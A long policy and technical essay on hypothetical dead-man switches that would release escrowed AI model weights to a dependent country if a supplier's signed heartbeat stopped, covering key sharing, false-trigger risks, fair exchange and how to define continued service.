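# Dead-man switches keyed to continued AI service and the risk of false triggering

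## What is a dead-man switch on AI weights, and why would anyone want one?

A dead-man switch on AI weights is a hypothetical safeguard for a country that depends on an AI model run by a foreign company. The company leaves an encrypted copy of the model with third parties and sends them a regular signal to show that the country still has service. If the signal stops for long enough, the third parties release the copy, and the country can run the model on its own machines. The design is appealing because nobody has to prove that the company broke its promise. The danger is that a broken cable or software failure could also stop the signal and trigger a release.

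### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves, and notes that people who have them can reuse or modify the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Developers store weights at various precisions, but if each weight took one byte, the file would be 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive.

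Most people who use a leading American model never hold such a file. They send a request to the supplier's data centre, where the model runs, and receive only the answer. "Supplier" here means the company, or the company together with the government whose orders it must obey. The supplier can refuse a customer's requests at any time, leaving the customer with nothing to run. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide after a US export-control order. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) records that one of the two models, Fable 5, was back for users everywhere by 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that this kind of access is a privilege that the producing state grants and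 can take back within days.

### Why a country would want more than a promise

A country could end its dependence by building a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, but few can. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

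A country might agree not to build its own frontier model if a supplier promises it lasting use of the supplier's model, with a remedy if the supplier breaks the promise. That promise is an access guarantee. The supplier gains a customer and loses a possible competitor, and a government that worries about dangerous models has one fewer country to monitor. The obvious precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states renounce nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, drew on that treaty for a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would let a country import the most advanced chips only if it met international safeguards on AI. That agreement would not require countries to abstain from building models. A country that does abstain takes on more risk than its supplier, because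 after five years without training a large model it has lost engineers and experience that it cannot quickly get back, while the supplier can end access within hours.

Governments began asking for assurances within days of the June suspension. At the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, leaders discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, as Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies, and one aim was to let G7 members build better defences against cyberattack. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for partners to help design the controls rather than receive "something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

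India received the most explicit assurance. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, told the South China Morning Post that American officials had said access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". According to Seth (2026), *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, the exchange took place on the sidelines of a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. This is one side's account of a spoken remark. As worded, the assurance covers only technology already provided, so it would not oblige Washington to share the next model. Krishnan mentioned no remedy if access were cut off anyway. He also said the Americans were considering reviewing models before release.

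Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital policy official, travelled to the same summit to sign the Pax Silica declaration. His "number one ask" was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but he went home without even an informal one, Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. Washington had been willing to give informal assurances on another issue, and France dropped its objections to the EU joining after hearing informally that members would not have to copy US chip export controls. Viola warned that limits on access would feed fears that outsiders could have critical technology "switched on and off", as Dinzeo reported in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (2026).

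A bare promise can reasonably be doubted even when it comes from a friendly government. The US government, which would have to keep this one, issued the June order and attaches conditions to its friendship. In August the State Department was reportedly drafting a letter to warn 35 countries that any of them that also joined Beijing's AI framework would lose its place in Pax Silica (Lazarus, 2026, *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race*). Membership of the alliance is separate from access to a model, but that may not reassure a country that depends on US goodwill for both.

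Reiners thinks the fear is overblown and sees the June order as a hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), using the only legal tool available. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, Reiners argues, it could do so in less self-destructive ways than shutting off its most profitable companies. Reiners concludes that Washington should guarantee access, because the fear itself pushes Europe towards other suppliers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, also sees the episode as an obstacle to the administration's plan to export American AI. If both are right, suppliers have a commercial reason to offer a stronger guarantee of access than a promise.

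A country can get some protection against losing AI service without receiving a model's weights. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* mentions suggestions that US cloud services would keep running for at least six months after a political decision to cut them off, which would leave time for diplomacy. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) suggests that some countries seek a position in the AI supply chain that they could use to secure continued access. But a notice period eventually ends, and few countries make anything that American AI companies cannot do without. A country with its own copy of the model could keep using it after the supplier stopped providing service.

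### Escrow, heartbeat and switch

In escrow, a third party holds an asset and hands it over only once agreed conditions are met. This is meant to take the decision away from the party that made the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow of money or AI chips to back a different promise, an American commitment to hold back on AI development. One weakness, according to the paper, is that a sum that matters today might be trivial to a country that has acquired powerful AI. Weights would probably hold their value better as a deposit, provided the supplier kept depositing its current models, because a more capable model would be a greater loss.

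In a dead-man switch, the deposit is the encrypted weights, and a custodian is any party that holds them or a share of the key. At fixed intervals, the supplier sends the custodians a heartbeat, a signed and dated message that keeps the weights locked. The agreement sets a deadline, which is how long the supplier can be silent before the switch triggers and the release process begins.

An everyday example is the pedal in a train cab, which the driver has to keep a foot on while the train moves. If the driver faints, the foot slips and the brakes come on automatically. A train that stops by mistake is merely late, and most dead-man switches likewise fall back to a state that does little harm when the signal fails. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that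 advanced AI chips should need a valid licence to keep working. A switch on AI weights differs from these because losing the signal activates something instead of shutting something down. It is closer to the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to allow a nuclear strike after an attack had killed the leadership. *Dead switches as AI safety tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives that system as the famous example of the type.

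The term "kill switch" has two meanings, which causes some confusion. In the European debate it means a foreign government's power to shut off a service. Engineers use it for an emergency shutdown system, such as those in refineries and chemical plants, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses it in that sense for AI. A dead-man switch on AI weights is a defence against a kill switch in the European sense.

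As of December 2026, there appears to be no treaty, contract or published proposal that would release AI weights when an expected signal stops. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that states are pursuing the same goal, assured access to foreign models, through legal arrangements without such a switch. The closest published mechanism is *Proof of retention*, another LessWrong post, in which an AI company publishes a proof that it still holds a model's weights. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the file. An outside auditor would have to confirm that the file is the real model, since a company could otherwise register a string of zeros and prove that it still holds those. The proofs resemble a heartbeat signal, but no weights are released if they stop. The post distinguishes preservation from release and lists creating no new copies as an advantage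 over escrow.

Allied diplomacy, however, is moving towards tighter control of sensitive technology. In November 2026, ten countries, including the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco that aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). A transfer by dead-man switch would be authorised, but the supplier would have authorised it years in advance and might no longer want it when the switch triggered.

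### Release on silence and release on a finding

An escrow of weights could also work without a heartbeat. The recipient, meaning the country that holds the guarantee, would complain that it had lost access, and an arbitrator or panel would examine the evidence. The custodians would release the weights only if the arbitrator or panel found a cutoff, meaning a loss of access that the supplier or its government chose and that the guarantee was meant to cover. This protects the supplier well, because the weights would not be released after a false complaint or an outage that nobody in authority chose, such as one caused by a fire in a data centre.

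The recipient has less protection, because the panel needs cooperation and time to reach a finding. The supplier can dispute the panel's authority, withhold its server logs, or describe the interruption as maintenance. Its government can also forbid it to take part. The weights stay locked during the dispute, so a supplier that only wants to delay benefits from prolonging it.

Release on silence shifts the burden to the supplier, which has to keep acting for the weights to stay locked. If it walks away, or its government orders it to stop cooperating, the countdown to release starts. The supplier can still prevent release, for instance by sending punctual heartbeats while it serves the recipient badly or not at all, or by putting pressure on the custodians. Release on silence is therefore a remedy for obstruction but a weak one for fraud. Its drawback is that a missing message doesn't show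 why it is missing, since an expired certificate can produce the same silence as a presidential order.

### Two unequal errors

Either arrangement can fail in two ways. A missed trigger is a real cutoff after which the weights stay locked. A false trigger starts the release process when no cutoff has happened. If nobody halts the process in time, the result is a false release, and the recipient has usable weights. If Reiners is right that deliberate cutoffs are unlikely, most of the long silences a switch detects would be accidental, so false triggers deserve more attention than the politics of 2026 would suggest.

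After a missed trigger, the custodians can often open the escrow a week late, or the supplier can restore service. The delay may still do lasting harm, for example if the lost model was helping to defend a power grid during an attack. A false release cannot be repaired this way, because the recipient can copy the file in hours, and if it hands the original back, nobody can be sure that no copies remain. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone with a model's weights may be able to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. That includes the recipient and anyone who steals its copy.

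The weights are useless, though, without computers to run them. For example, a 2.8-terabyte file would fill the memory of fifteen AI chips with 192 gigabytes each, and that would hold only one copy of the model. Serving a country's hospitals, banks and offices would take far more chips. Woodward and Rogoyski include control over inference, the running of a finished model, among the forms of sovereignty that states can achieve even if they cannot train a frontier model. But the recipient would have to buy the machines before any cutoff, quite possibly from the country it was insuring itself against, and the EU's failed request in Washington covered chips as well as models. A shortage of chips also reduces the benefit of a justified release more than the harm of a mistaken one, because a leaked copy can reach someone who has the machines.

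## How would the switch work, step by step?

Nobody has built such a switch, but most of its parts exist. Suppose one supplier deals with one recipient and nine custodians, and any five custodians can together unlock the weights. The supplier must send a heartbeat every day, and the deadline is thirty days. These figures are illustrative, and the right deadline is a separate question.

### Locking the weights

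The supplier encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key. The encrypted file can be kept on ordinary storage, because a thief who copies it can't read it without the key. At least three custodians should each hold a full copy, because if the only copy were lost, there would be nothing to release. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, which takes under 40 minutes to send at ten gigabits per second.

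The key is only 32 bytes long, so it is far easier to divide than the file. *Storing and Retrieving Secrets on a Blockchain* (Goyal, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2020) suggests the same approach for any large secret, which is to encrypt it, store the result publicly and share out only the key. The paper uses Adi Shamir's 1979 method to divide the key.

Shamir's method is easiest to understand when any two shares are enough to recover the secret. The supplier picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret. If the secret is 7, the line might be 7 + 3x, and custodians 1, 2 and 3 receive its heights at those points, 10, 13 and 16. One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Two custodians can combine their points to work out the line and recover the 7. To require five shares, the supplier uses a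 curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, so that four shares do not narrow down the secret.

Once the custodians publish their shares, anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could read it, so the supplier adds an inner layer of encryption that only the recipient's private key can open. The recipient has to keep that key safe for years, because a release is worthless without it.

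The supplier makes the key and deals the shares. *ETHTID* (2021) describes two earlier projects with the same arrangement, Kill Cord and Kimono, which split a decryption key among computers on the Ethereum blockchain and pay them to publish their shares at the right time. It lists the need to trust the dealer as a limitation. With AI weights, the dealer's knowledge of the key is harmless because the supplier already has the weights. But a supplier might hand out shares that do not fit together, and nobody would notice until the day of a release. A custodian could also publish a false share. If only five shares arrive and one is false, the recipient gets a useless key and cannot tell who is to blame.

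The remedy is a public commitment, a short value that locks in the curve without revealing it. Goyal and colleagues use one that lets each custodian check its share when it arrives and anyone check a share once it is published. According to *Send Message to the Future?* (2024), several recent schemes that pay people to hold secrets have no such check at release.

### The heartbeat

Every day each custodian sends the supplier a fresh random number as a challenge. The supplier collects the nine challenges and answers all the custodians with one message.

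| Part of the message | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Sequence number, one higher each day | Someone records an old heartbeat and sends it again |
| Date | The parties disagree about which day a message covers |
| The nine challenges | The supplier signs years of heartbeats in advance |
| Model identifier | A heartbeat for a different or older model passes for this one |
| Fingerprint of the latest deposit | The custodians keep an outdated or damaged file without noticing |
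| Digital signature over everything above | An outsider forges or alters a heartbeat |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file, and any change to the file changes it. Only someone with the supplier's signing key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. The whole message is a few hundred bytes. Each custodian looks for its own challenge in the list, so it does not have to trust the other eight custodians' random numbers.

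*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes combining signatures and random numbers in this way for AI chips. Each chip would run only with a signed licence that matches a random number the chip generates, so an old licence could not be reused.

A working heartbeat system shows what goes wrong when heartbeats don't have to answer a challenge. *SpexPay* (Al Barat, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses heartbeats to bill people for short-term use of radio frequencies. The user's device starts from a random number and runs it repeatedly through a one-way function, adding the session's identifier and a position number at each step. It registers the last result and then reveals the earlier ones in reverse order, about one every five minutes. The operator can check each value against the one before but cannot work out the next. An old value has the wrong position number, so resending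 it doesn't work.

However, the device computes the entire chain before the session begins. This is harmless when the session lasts a day and the chain is used for billing. But a supplier with a similar chain could load ten years of heartbeats, about 3,650, onto a small server and withdraw the service the next morning while the server kept sending them. Challenges prevent this because the custodians have not yet drawn the numbers that later heartbeats must contain.

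Fresh challenges also prevent most replays, so the sequence number is partly redundant. It is still worth including because it protects a custodian whose random number generator repeats values and lets a custodian that has been offline tell how many messages it missed.

A machine could answer the challenges automatically every morning, even after the model had stopped serving anyone. A correct heartbeat in this basic form therefore proves only that someone kept the signing key in use that day, and deciding what it should certify about the service is harder.

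### From silence to release

When a valid heartbeat arrives, the custodian resets its own thirty-day timer. It sends nothing to the other custodians and leaves its share where it is. If the signature is invalid or the challenge is missing, the timer keeps running.

The switch also needs a rule for late messages. *RT-ByzCast* (Kozhaya, Decouchant and Esteves-Verissimo, 2018), a messaging method for power grids and factories, treats a late message as lost. A custodian could do the same with little harm, because one lost day uses up only one of the thirty. Kozhaya and colleagues also assume that every honest participant has a secure clock that agrees with the others. Differences of a few minutes hardly matter against a thirty-day deadline, but a custodian whose clock jumped forward by a month would publish its share at once. That share alone would open nothing, but if all nine custodians took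 the time from the same source, one fault could move all their clocks forward and cause them all to publish.

The custodians should warn the supplier after the first missed day. Otherwise the supplier might send heartbeats for a month without realizing that the network was losing them.

After thirty days without a heartbeat, each custodian publishes its share. The recipient checks the shares against the commitment and computes the key from any five valid ones. It removes the outer layer of encryption with that key, opens the inner layer with its own private key and loads the model onto its machines. Once five valid shares are public, a late heartbeat cannot reverse the process. Releasing the weights only into sealed hardware might still limit what the recipient can do with them.

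### Five of nine

With a threshold of t out of n, any t custodians can release the weights. Blocking a release takes n − t + 1 refusals, because that leaves one share too few. With nine custodians, the two numbers always add up to ten, so raising the threshold to protect against a wrongful release makes a rightful one easier to block.

| Threshold | Custodians who can release | Refusals that block |
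|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |

Requiring seven of the nine custodians to approve a release would give more protection against a false release, which is permanent, whereas a missed trigger can often be corrected. But a supplier that wanted to keep the weights locked would then need to win over only three custodians. Requiring five makes wrongful release and wrongful blocking equally hard, because each takes five custodians. If the supplier and the recipient each appointed three custodians and agreed on three neutral ones, either side would need two of the neutral custodians to get its way.

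Some invented probabilities illustrate the threshold's effect. Suppose each custodian has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly publishing its share in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that five or more do so is about 1 in 80 million. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when a real cutoff comes, the chance that at least five are unreachable is about 1 in 1,100.

The calculation leaves out the most likely cause of a false trigger, which is an accidental interruption in the supplier's messages that all nine custodians rely on. If a fire destroys the supplier's signing machine and nobody replaces it in time, all nine timers run out and all nine custodians publish, as the rules require. The threshold protects the weights against bad or careless custodians, but not against an interruption that affects every custodian.

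Custodians will also come and go over the years. Goyal and colleagues use a hand-off that moves the secret to a new group without anyone rebuilding it, and every operation in their prototype finishes in seconds. The basic idea is to add a random curve that equals zero at x = 0. In the example above, adding 2x to the line 7 + 3x gives 7 + 5x. The secret is still 7, but the three shares are now 12, 17 and 22. A thief who combined custodian 1's old share, 10, with custodian 2's new share, 17, would get 3 instead of 7. Five old custodians who kept their shares could still rebuild the key, so the method depends on custodians deleting their old shares.

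There is some evidence that independent institutions can run a shared key reliably for years. The League of Entropy, a network of companies, universities and foundations, jointly signs a new number every 30 seconds. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler) reports that the network had 23 nodes and had never been down since its launch in 2020. But its members sign constantly, so they notice faults quickly. A custodian of weights, by contrast, might check messages for ten years before it had to publish anything.

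### Why encryption alone cannot do the job

Someone could bribe, hack or threaten the custodians, so a scheme that doesn't need them would be better, if possible. The most promising tool is witness encryption, which encrypts a message using a statement instead of a key. Anyone who has a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt the message. For example, if the statement is that a certain sudoku has a solution, anyone who has the solution can decrypt the message.

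In 2020, Goyal and colleagues wrote that no practical version of the strong form they needed existed, and designed a committee of custodians to do the same job. Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*, have since presented a practical scheme for any statement whose proof a computer can check efficiently. The locked message takes up 7.88 GiB, which is small compared with a frontier model, and encryption takes seconds on a laptop. An earlier construction would need more than 100 billion GiB for the same task. Users must still trust the setup, because anyone who kept the secret random numbers used in it could open every message locked with it.

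With such a scheme, a supplier could lock the key so that a signed release order, serving as the witness, would unlock it. A missed heartbeat leaves nothing that could serve as a witness. The recipient would run the decryption on its own machines and choose the inputs, so it could leave out every heartbeat it had received. No calculation could distinguish a heartbeat the supplier never sent from one the recipient had hidden.

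A public log would solve part of this problem. If the supplier had to post its heartbeats on a blockchain, thirty days of blocks without one could serve as the witness. Tse and colleagues note that cryptographers have already proposed locking a message until a blockchain reaches a given length. But the people who add blocks to the chain would then decide whether a heartbeat got in, so they would replace the nine custodians as judges of the supplier's silence. A recipient with enough computing power might also build a private version of the chain that contained no heartbeats.

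Even designs that hide the secret from every human rely on somebody to watch for missed check-ins. *Dead Man's Switch*, a forum post about the Enigma network, outlines a program that stores the secret where no operator can read it, but pays "time-keepers" to monitor whether the user checks in. They cannot leak the secret because they never hold it, but the switch depends on them to keep watching. They are needed because, although a message can be verified mathematically, detecting that none came takes somebody who was listening at the time and had a clock.

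A time lock does not remove the need for a judge. Gailly and colleagues built one on the League of Entropy, whose signature on each numbered round also serves as the key to any message locked to that round. A supplier could lock the weights to the round thirty days ahead, 86,400 rounds away, and give the file to the recipient. After thirty days, the recipient could open the file whether or not the service had stopped. The supplier could send another copy with a later date, but this would not change the first copy. By Gailly and colleagues' definition of a time lock, even the person who encrypted the message cannot prevent its decryption after the set time. A heartbeat can keep the weights locked only if it goes to someone who still holds part of what the recipient needs.

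An older kind of time lock is a puzzle that should take a known amount of computing to solve. It has the same flaw, and it also measures time unreliably. Ron Rivest set one in 1999 that was meant to last 35 years, but it was solved in 2019. One solution took 3.5 years on an ordinary processor, and another took two months on specialised hardware.

### How inheritance schemes handle silence

Owners of cryptocurrency face a similar problem. Whoever knows the key controls the money, so the key has to reach the heirs, but only after the owner's death. Prost (2026) writes in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* that most products in use rely on a dead-man switch.

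*On the Heritage of Crypto Assets* (Prost, 2022) describes one of them, Sarcophagus. The owner encrypts a file so that only the heir can read it, then adds an outer layer of encryption that a paid operator, called an archaeologist, can remove. If the owner doesn't renew the outer layer by a set date, the archaeologist removes it and the heir can open the file. The two layers match those in the design for weights, and the archaeologist, like the custodians, has to track the date and decide whether a renewal came.

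The Sarcophagus planning document *Digging Fees Update Spec* adds a date after which the owner cannot renew, because archaeologists could otherwise never leave. The owner can then bury the file, which retires it unopened, or let it open. An access guarantee needs a similar clause, since custodians will not serve forever. If the contract had no expiry clause, the last heartbeat would start the countdown to a release that nobody intended.

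Prost (2022) objects in *Inheritance and Blockchain* that a dead-man switch requires constant vigilance. The system would treat an owner in a coma as dead, and an attacker could produce the same result by blocking the owner's access. A longer delay makes it less likely that the switch will open the estate of someone who is only travelling, but it also keeps every rightful heir waiting longer. A supplier that had lost its signing key would be in much the same position as the owner in a coma, because it could not show the switch that it was still operating.

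Prost's alternative, the Tales from the Crypt protocol, starts when witnesses testify to the owner's death by paying money into a public account, rather than when the owner goes silent. Once the total reaches a threshold, a deliberation period begins. If the owner moves any money during that period, the process stops and the owner can keep what the witnesses paid, which makes a false report expensive. Otherwise, a group of registrars who hold shares of a key decrypt the document that links the owner's name to the owner's account.

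The November 2026 revision keeps the deliberation period but changes the proof of life. In the original version, the network was supposed to monitor the owner's account, but it had no way to identify that account because only the owner's name was public. In the revised version, the owner signs a message from the public account instead. But a thief who steals the signing key can keep declaring a dead owner alive. Likewise, someone with a stolen copy of the supplier's signing key could keep the weights locked after a cutoff.

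The revision also adds a physical confirmation by making the document's key depend on two secrets. The registrars publish one after the deliberation period. The other comes from measuring the microscopic relief of a glass disc, of which only three to five copies exist. Someone who holds a disc has to take it out of storage, measure it and publish the resulting key. If nobody does so within a further period, the process ends, so a false alarm fails even if the owner never answers it. The witnesses then get their money back, less a fee.

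A switch on AI weights could use the same step, so that silence would start the process but not complete it. If the supplier's signing machine broke down while the model kept answering questions, the disc holders could see that service was continuing and would leave their discs in the vault. The drawback is that a second group could also prevent a release by not acting. With three discs, a supplier could block a release by stopping the three disc holders, instead of five of the nine custodians. For large estates, Prost suggests requiring several disc holders to confirm, which makes a wrongful release harder but blocking even easier.

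Prost has not built the disc, and calls its physical figures estimates and the security arguments informal. A secret number written on paper and kept in a bank vault would serve much of the same purpose, but a dishonest keeper could copy it in seconds.

A deposit is a weaker safeguard for model weights than for estates. The registrars post a deposit that they forfeit if they cheat, but Prost concedes that under the original protocol bribery works as soon as the bribe exceeds the expected loss. The weights of a frontier model could be worth more to a rival state than any deposit a custodian could plausibly post, so the custodians would have to be institutions with legal duties and a reputation to lose.

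### Keeping the deposit current

A deposit loses value whenever the supplier releases a better model. The supplier then has to encrypt the new weights, send out the new file and distribute nine new key shares. It should use a new key each time, because anyone who obtained a reused key could open every deposit encrypted with it. The custodians should delete the old files and shares, although nobody can be certain that they have.

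The fingerprint in the heartbeat lets a custodian check whether its file is current. If the fingerprint doesn't match, the custodian should complain but still count the heartbeat. If custodians treated a mismatch as a missed heartbeat, a delayed upload could lead them to release the weights.

*Proof of retention* estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. A custodian could use the proofs described in that post to show that it still has the encrypted file.

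Such a proof does not show that the file contains a working model, and nobody can run a model while it is encrypted. Commercial escrow avoids this problem by relying on a trusted agent. Codekeeper, for example, says its *AI escrow* offers daily automatic updates of the deposit and a test that the customer's AI system runs from the deposited files. However, an agent that can run the files can also copy them.

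For frontier weights, the test has to come before encryption. An auditor could visit the supplier, load the weights on clean machines and put the same questions to this copy and to the live service. The machines should contain only what is going into the deposit, so that the test also shows whether anything else the recipient will need is missing, such as the software that runs the model, its settings or instructions. If the answers match closely enough, the auditor watches the encryption and records the fingerprint of the result.

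The custodians need testing as well. Prost's revised protocol includes a small sum that the heirs can claim while the owner is alive, to practise using the disc and the reading device. Each disc holder also has to prove once a year that the disc is still readable. For a switch on weights, the supplier could deposit a small model that is already public, lock it with a separate key shared among the same nine custodians and stop its heartbeats once a year. This drill would show the recipient whether five valid shares arrived and whether its engineers could get the model running. A custodian might publish its share of the real key by mistake during the drill, but the weights would stay locked unless five custodians did so.

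## What must the heartbeat prove?

A machine can keep answering the custodians' challenges after service has stopped, so the heartbeat must also include evidence about the service itself. That evidence could come from the supplier, the recipient or an outsider who tests the service.

### The supplier's statement

The simplest evidence of continued service is a line in the signed message, such as "we answered 4.1 million of the recipient's requests yesterday". The supplier runs the servers, so it knows the true figure. It also has the strongest reason to lie after cutting off service, because one false line a day would keep the weights locked.

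Outsiders can't check the line from the message alone, and even customers see little of what happens behind the interface. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) notes that users of a closed service cannot verify how the model behaves, and that its owner can alter answers or change the model without their consent. If the company lies, the recipient at least has a signed, dated document that could be taken to court. That may deter a company acting alone, but probably not one acting on its government's orders.

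### The recipient's receipt

The recipient could instead sign a receipt each evening, which the supplier would copy into its next heartbeat. The supplier cannot forge the receipt, and a recipient that has really lost access will not sign one. But the recipient could also refuse to sign even when service was perfect, and after thirty refusals it would receive the weights.

Changing when the recipient signs does not help, because a supplier that gets the receipt in the morning can then provide nothing, while a recipient that signs in the evening can take the service and withhold the receipt. Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem, in which two parties who distrust each other want to swap digital items so that either both get what they expect or neither gains anything.

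No procedure can guarantee a fair exchange of a service for a receipt without outside help. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner retell a proof of this that Even and Yacobi published in 1980. Suppose there is a fair procedure in which the two sides send messages back and forth. At some point, one of the recipient's messages gives the supplier the last thing it needs for a valid receipt. A distrustful recipient sends that message only if it already has the service. But it could then stop before sending the message and leave the supplier without a receipt, so the procedure is not fair.

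A better network would not solve the problem. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even in a synchronous system, where messages arrive within a known time, fair exchange needs a participant whom all the others trust from the start.

The two sides could trade in small steps, with one receipt for every thousand answers, so that neither risks more than a thousand answers. That may be good enough for ordinary commerce, but a dead-man switch releases the weights once enough receipts are missing, and the weights are far more valuable than the answers.

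A custodian who sees no receipt cannot tell from that alone whether the supplier withheld the service or the recipient withheld the receipt.

### Probes by a third party

The trusted third party does not need to handle every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol for swapping digital signatures in which the third party steps in only if one side cheats or crashes. A switch could work similarly. The recipient would normally sign a receipt without involving the third party, but if the receipt were missing, the supplier could ask the third party to confirm that it had provided the service.

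The third party cannot establish afterwards whether an answer arrived on time. Pagnia and colleagues observe that when an item loses value with time, only the receiver knows when it arrived, and even a trusted third party cannot settle a dispute about delay. An answer that a hospital needed at noon is such an item. The third party therefore has to test the service as it runs, by sending its own requests, called probes, and recording the answers.

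A probe's result can depend on where it is sent from. A tester in Geneva might get normal service while the supplier blocks every account in the recipient country. A tester inside the country would notice the block, but the recipient could produce the same result by unplugging the tester's equipment. If outside probes succeed and inside probes fail, then, as with a missing receipt, the custodians cannot tell whether the supplier or the recipient is responsible. Placing the equipment in several organisations, each with its own internet connection, would make tampering harder but would not rule it out.

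| Evidence | Who can falsify it | What the lie gains |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | The supplier | The weights stay locked after a cutoff |
| Recipient's receipt | The recipient, by refusing to sign | The recipient gets the weights while service continues |
| Third party's probes | The tester, by reporting falsely | Whatever the party that bribed or threatened the tester wants |
| Third party's probes | The supplier, by treating probes better than other requests | The weights stay locked after a cutoff |
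| Third party's probes | The recipient, by blocking probes sent from its territory | The recipient gets the weights while service continues |

### Defining continued service

Testers also need a precise description of what they are checking. Pagnia and colleagues make this point and give "high performance" as an example of a promise too vague to verify. "Continued access" is just as vague. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into the part of the model that a developer shares, what people may do with it, and which groups may do it. For example, a country whose hospitals use a specially adapted version of a model could lose that version while everyone kept the ordinary one.

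A contract would need terms that somebody can measure. The figures below are illustrations. Tokens are the word fragments in which suppliers count text.

| Term | Possible wording | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The named version, or a successor that meets the quality term | Substitution tests |
| Capacity | At least 20 billion tokens a day | Both sides' traffic records |
| Speed | 95 of 100 requests get a first word within three seconds | Probes |
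| Price | No higher than the supplier charges customers at home | Invoices and price lists |
| Quality | Within 5 percentage points of the original score on 1,000 secret tasks | Probes |
| Users | Every organisation on an agreed list | Probes from those organisations' accounts |

The margin in the quality term must allow for random variation in scores. If a model solves 80 per cent of such tasks on average, its score on a set of 1,000 will typically vary by about 1.3 points by chance alone. The original score has the same kind of error, so a margin of one point would produce frequent complaints against an honest supplier.

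Failing to meet one of these terms should not automatically count as a cutoff. Releasing the weights over a slow week would be disproportionate when a refund can make up for it. The contract therefore needs a much lower threshold, below which service counts as having stopped.

### Hard cases

Suppliers often retire a model and replace it with a better one. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the switch from outside and then found it recorded in the company's public log. The replacement was larger, but a customer who had spent months adapting software to the old model might still have lost something. If the guarantee named one version forever, the supplier would have to keep running obsolete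 models to avoid a release, but allowing any successor would let the supplier choose a worse one. A reasonable compromise is to allow retirement after a year's notice, provided the successor does at least as well on tasks the recipient has chosen and kept secret.

Quiet throttling is harder to handle. A supplier could answer every request but make heavy users wait, and a tester who sends a few hundred requests a day would never send enough to be slowed. Measuring capacity requires using it, so the best evidence is the traffic of the recipient's own large users. A supplier could also keep service just above the contract's minimum. A rule based on total service over three months would limit this better than a daily one, but would react more slowly.

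A price rise can have the same effect as a cutoff, since few hospitals would keep using a model that cost a hundred times more. Fixing the price in dollars would protect the recipient from that but could soon leave it overpaying. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's September 2026 prices as 20 cents per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna and 10 cents for the newer GPT-6 Luna. Tying a price cap to what customers pay in the supplier's home market avoids this problem. The cap should include export taxes, or the supplier's government could price the recipient out even if the company didn't change its list price.

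Quality can also fall by accident. Chauvin and colleagues report that software faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A supplier might deliberately cause a similar drop by sending some requests to a weaker model under the same name.

### Detecting a substituted model

Most research on model substitution concerns companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Resellers substitute models to save money, but a supplier might do it to hold a country back without triggering the switch. The supplier's own previous model would be a convenient substitute.

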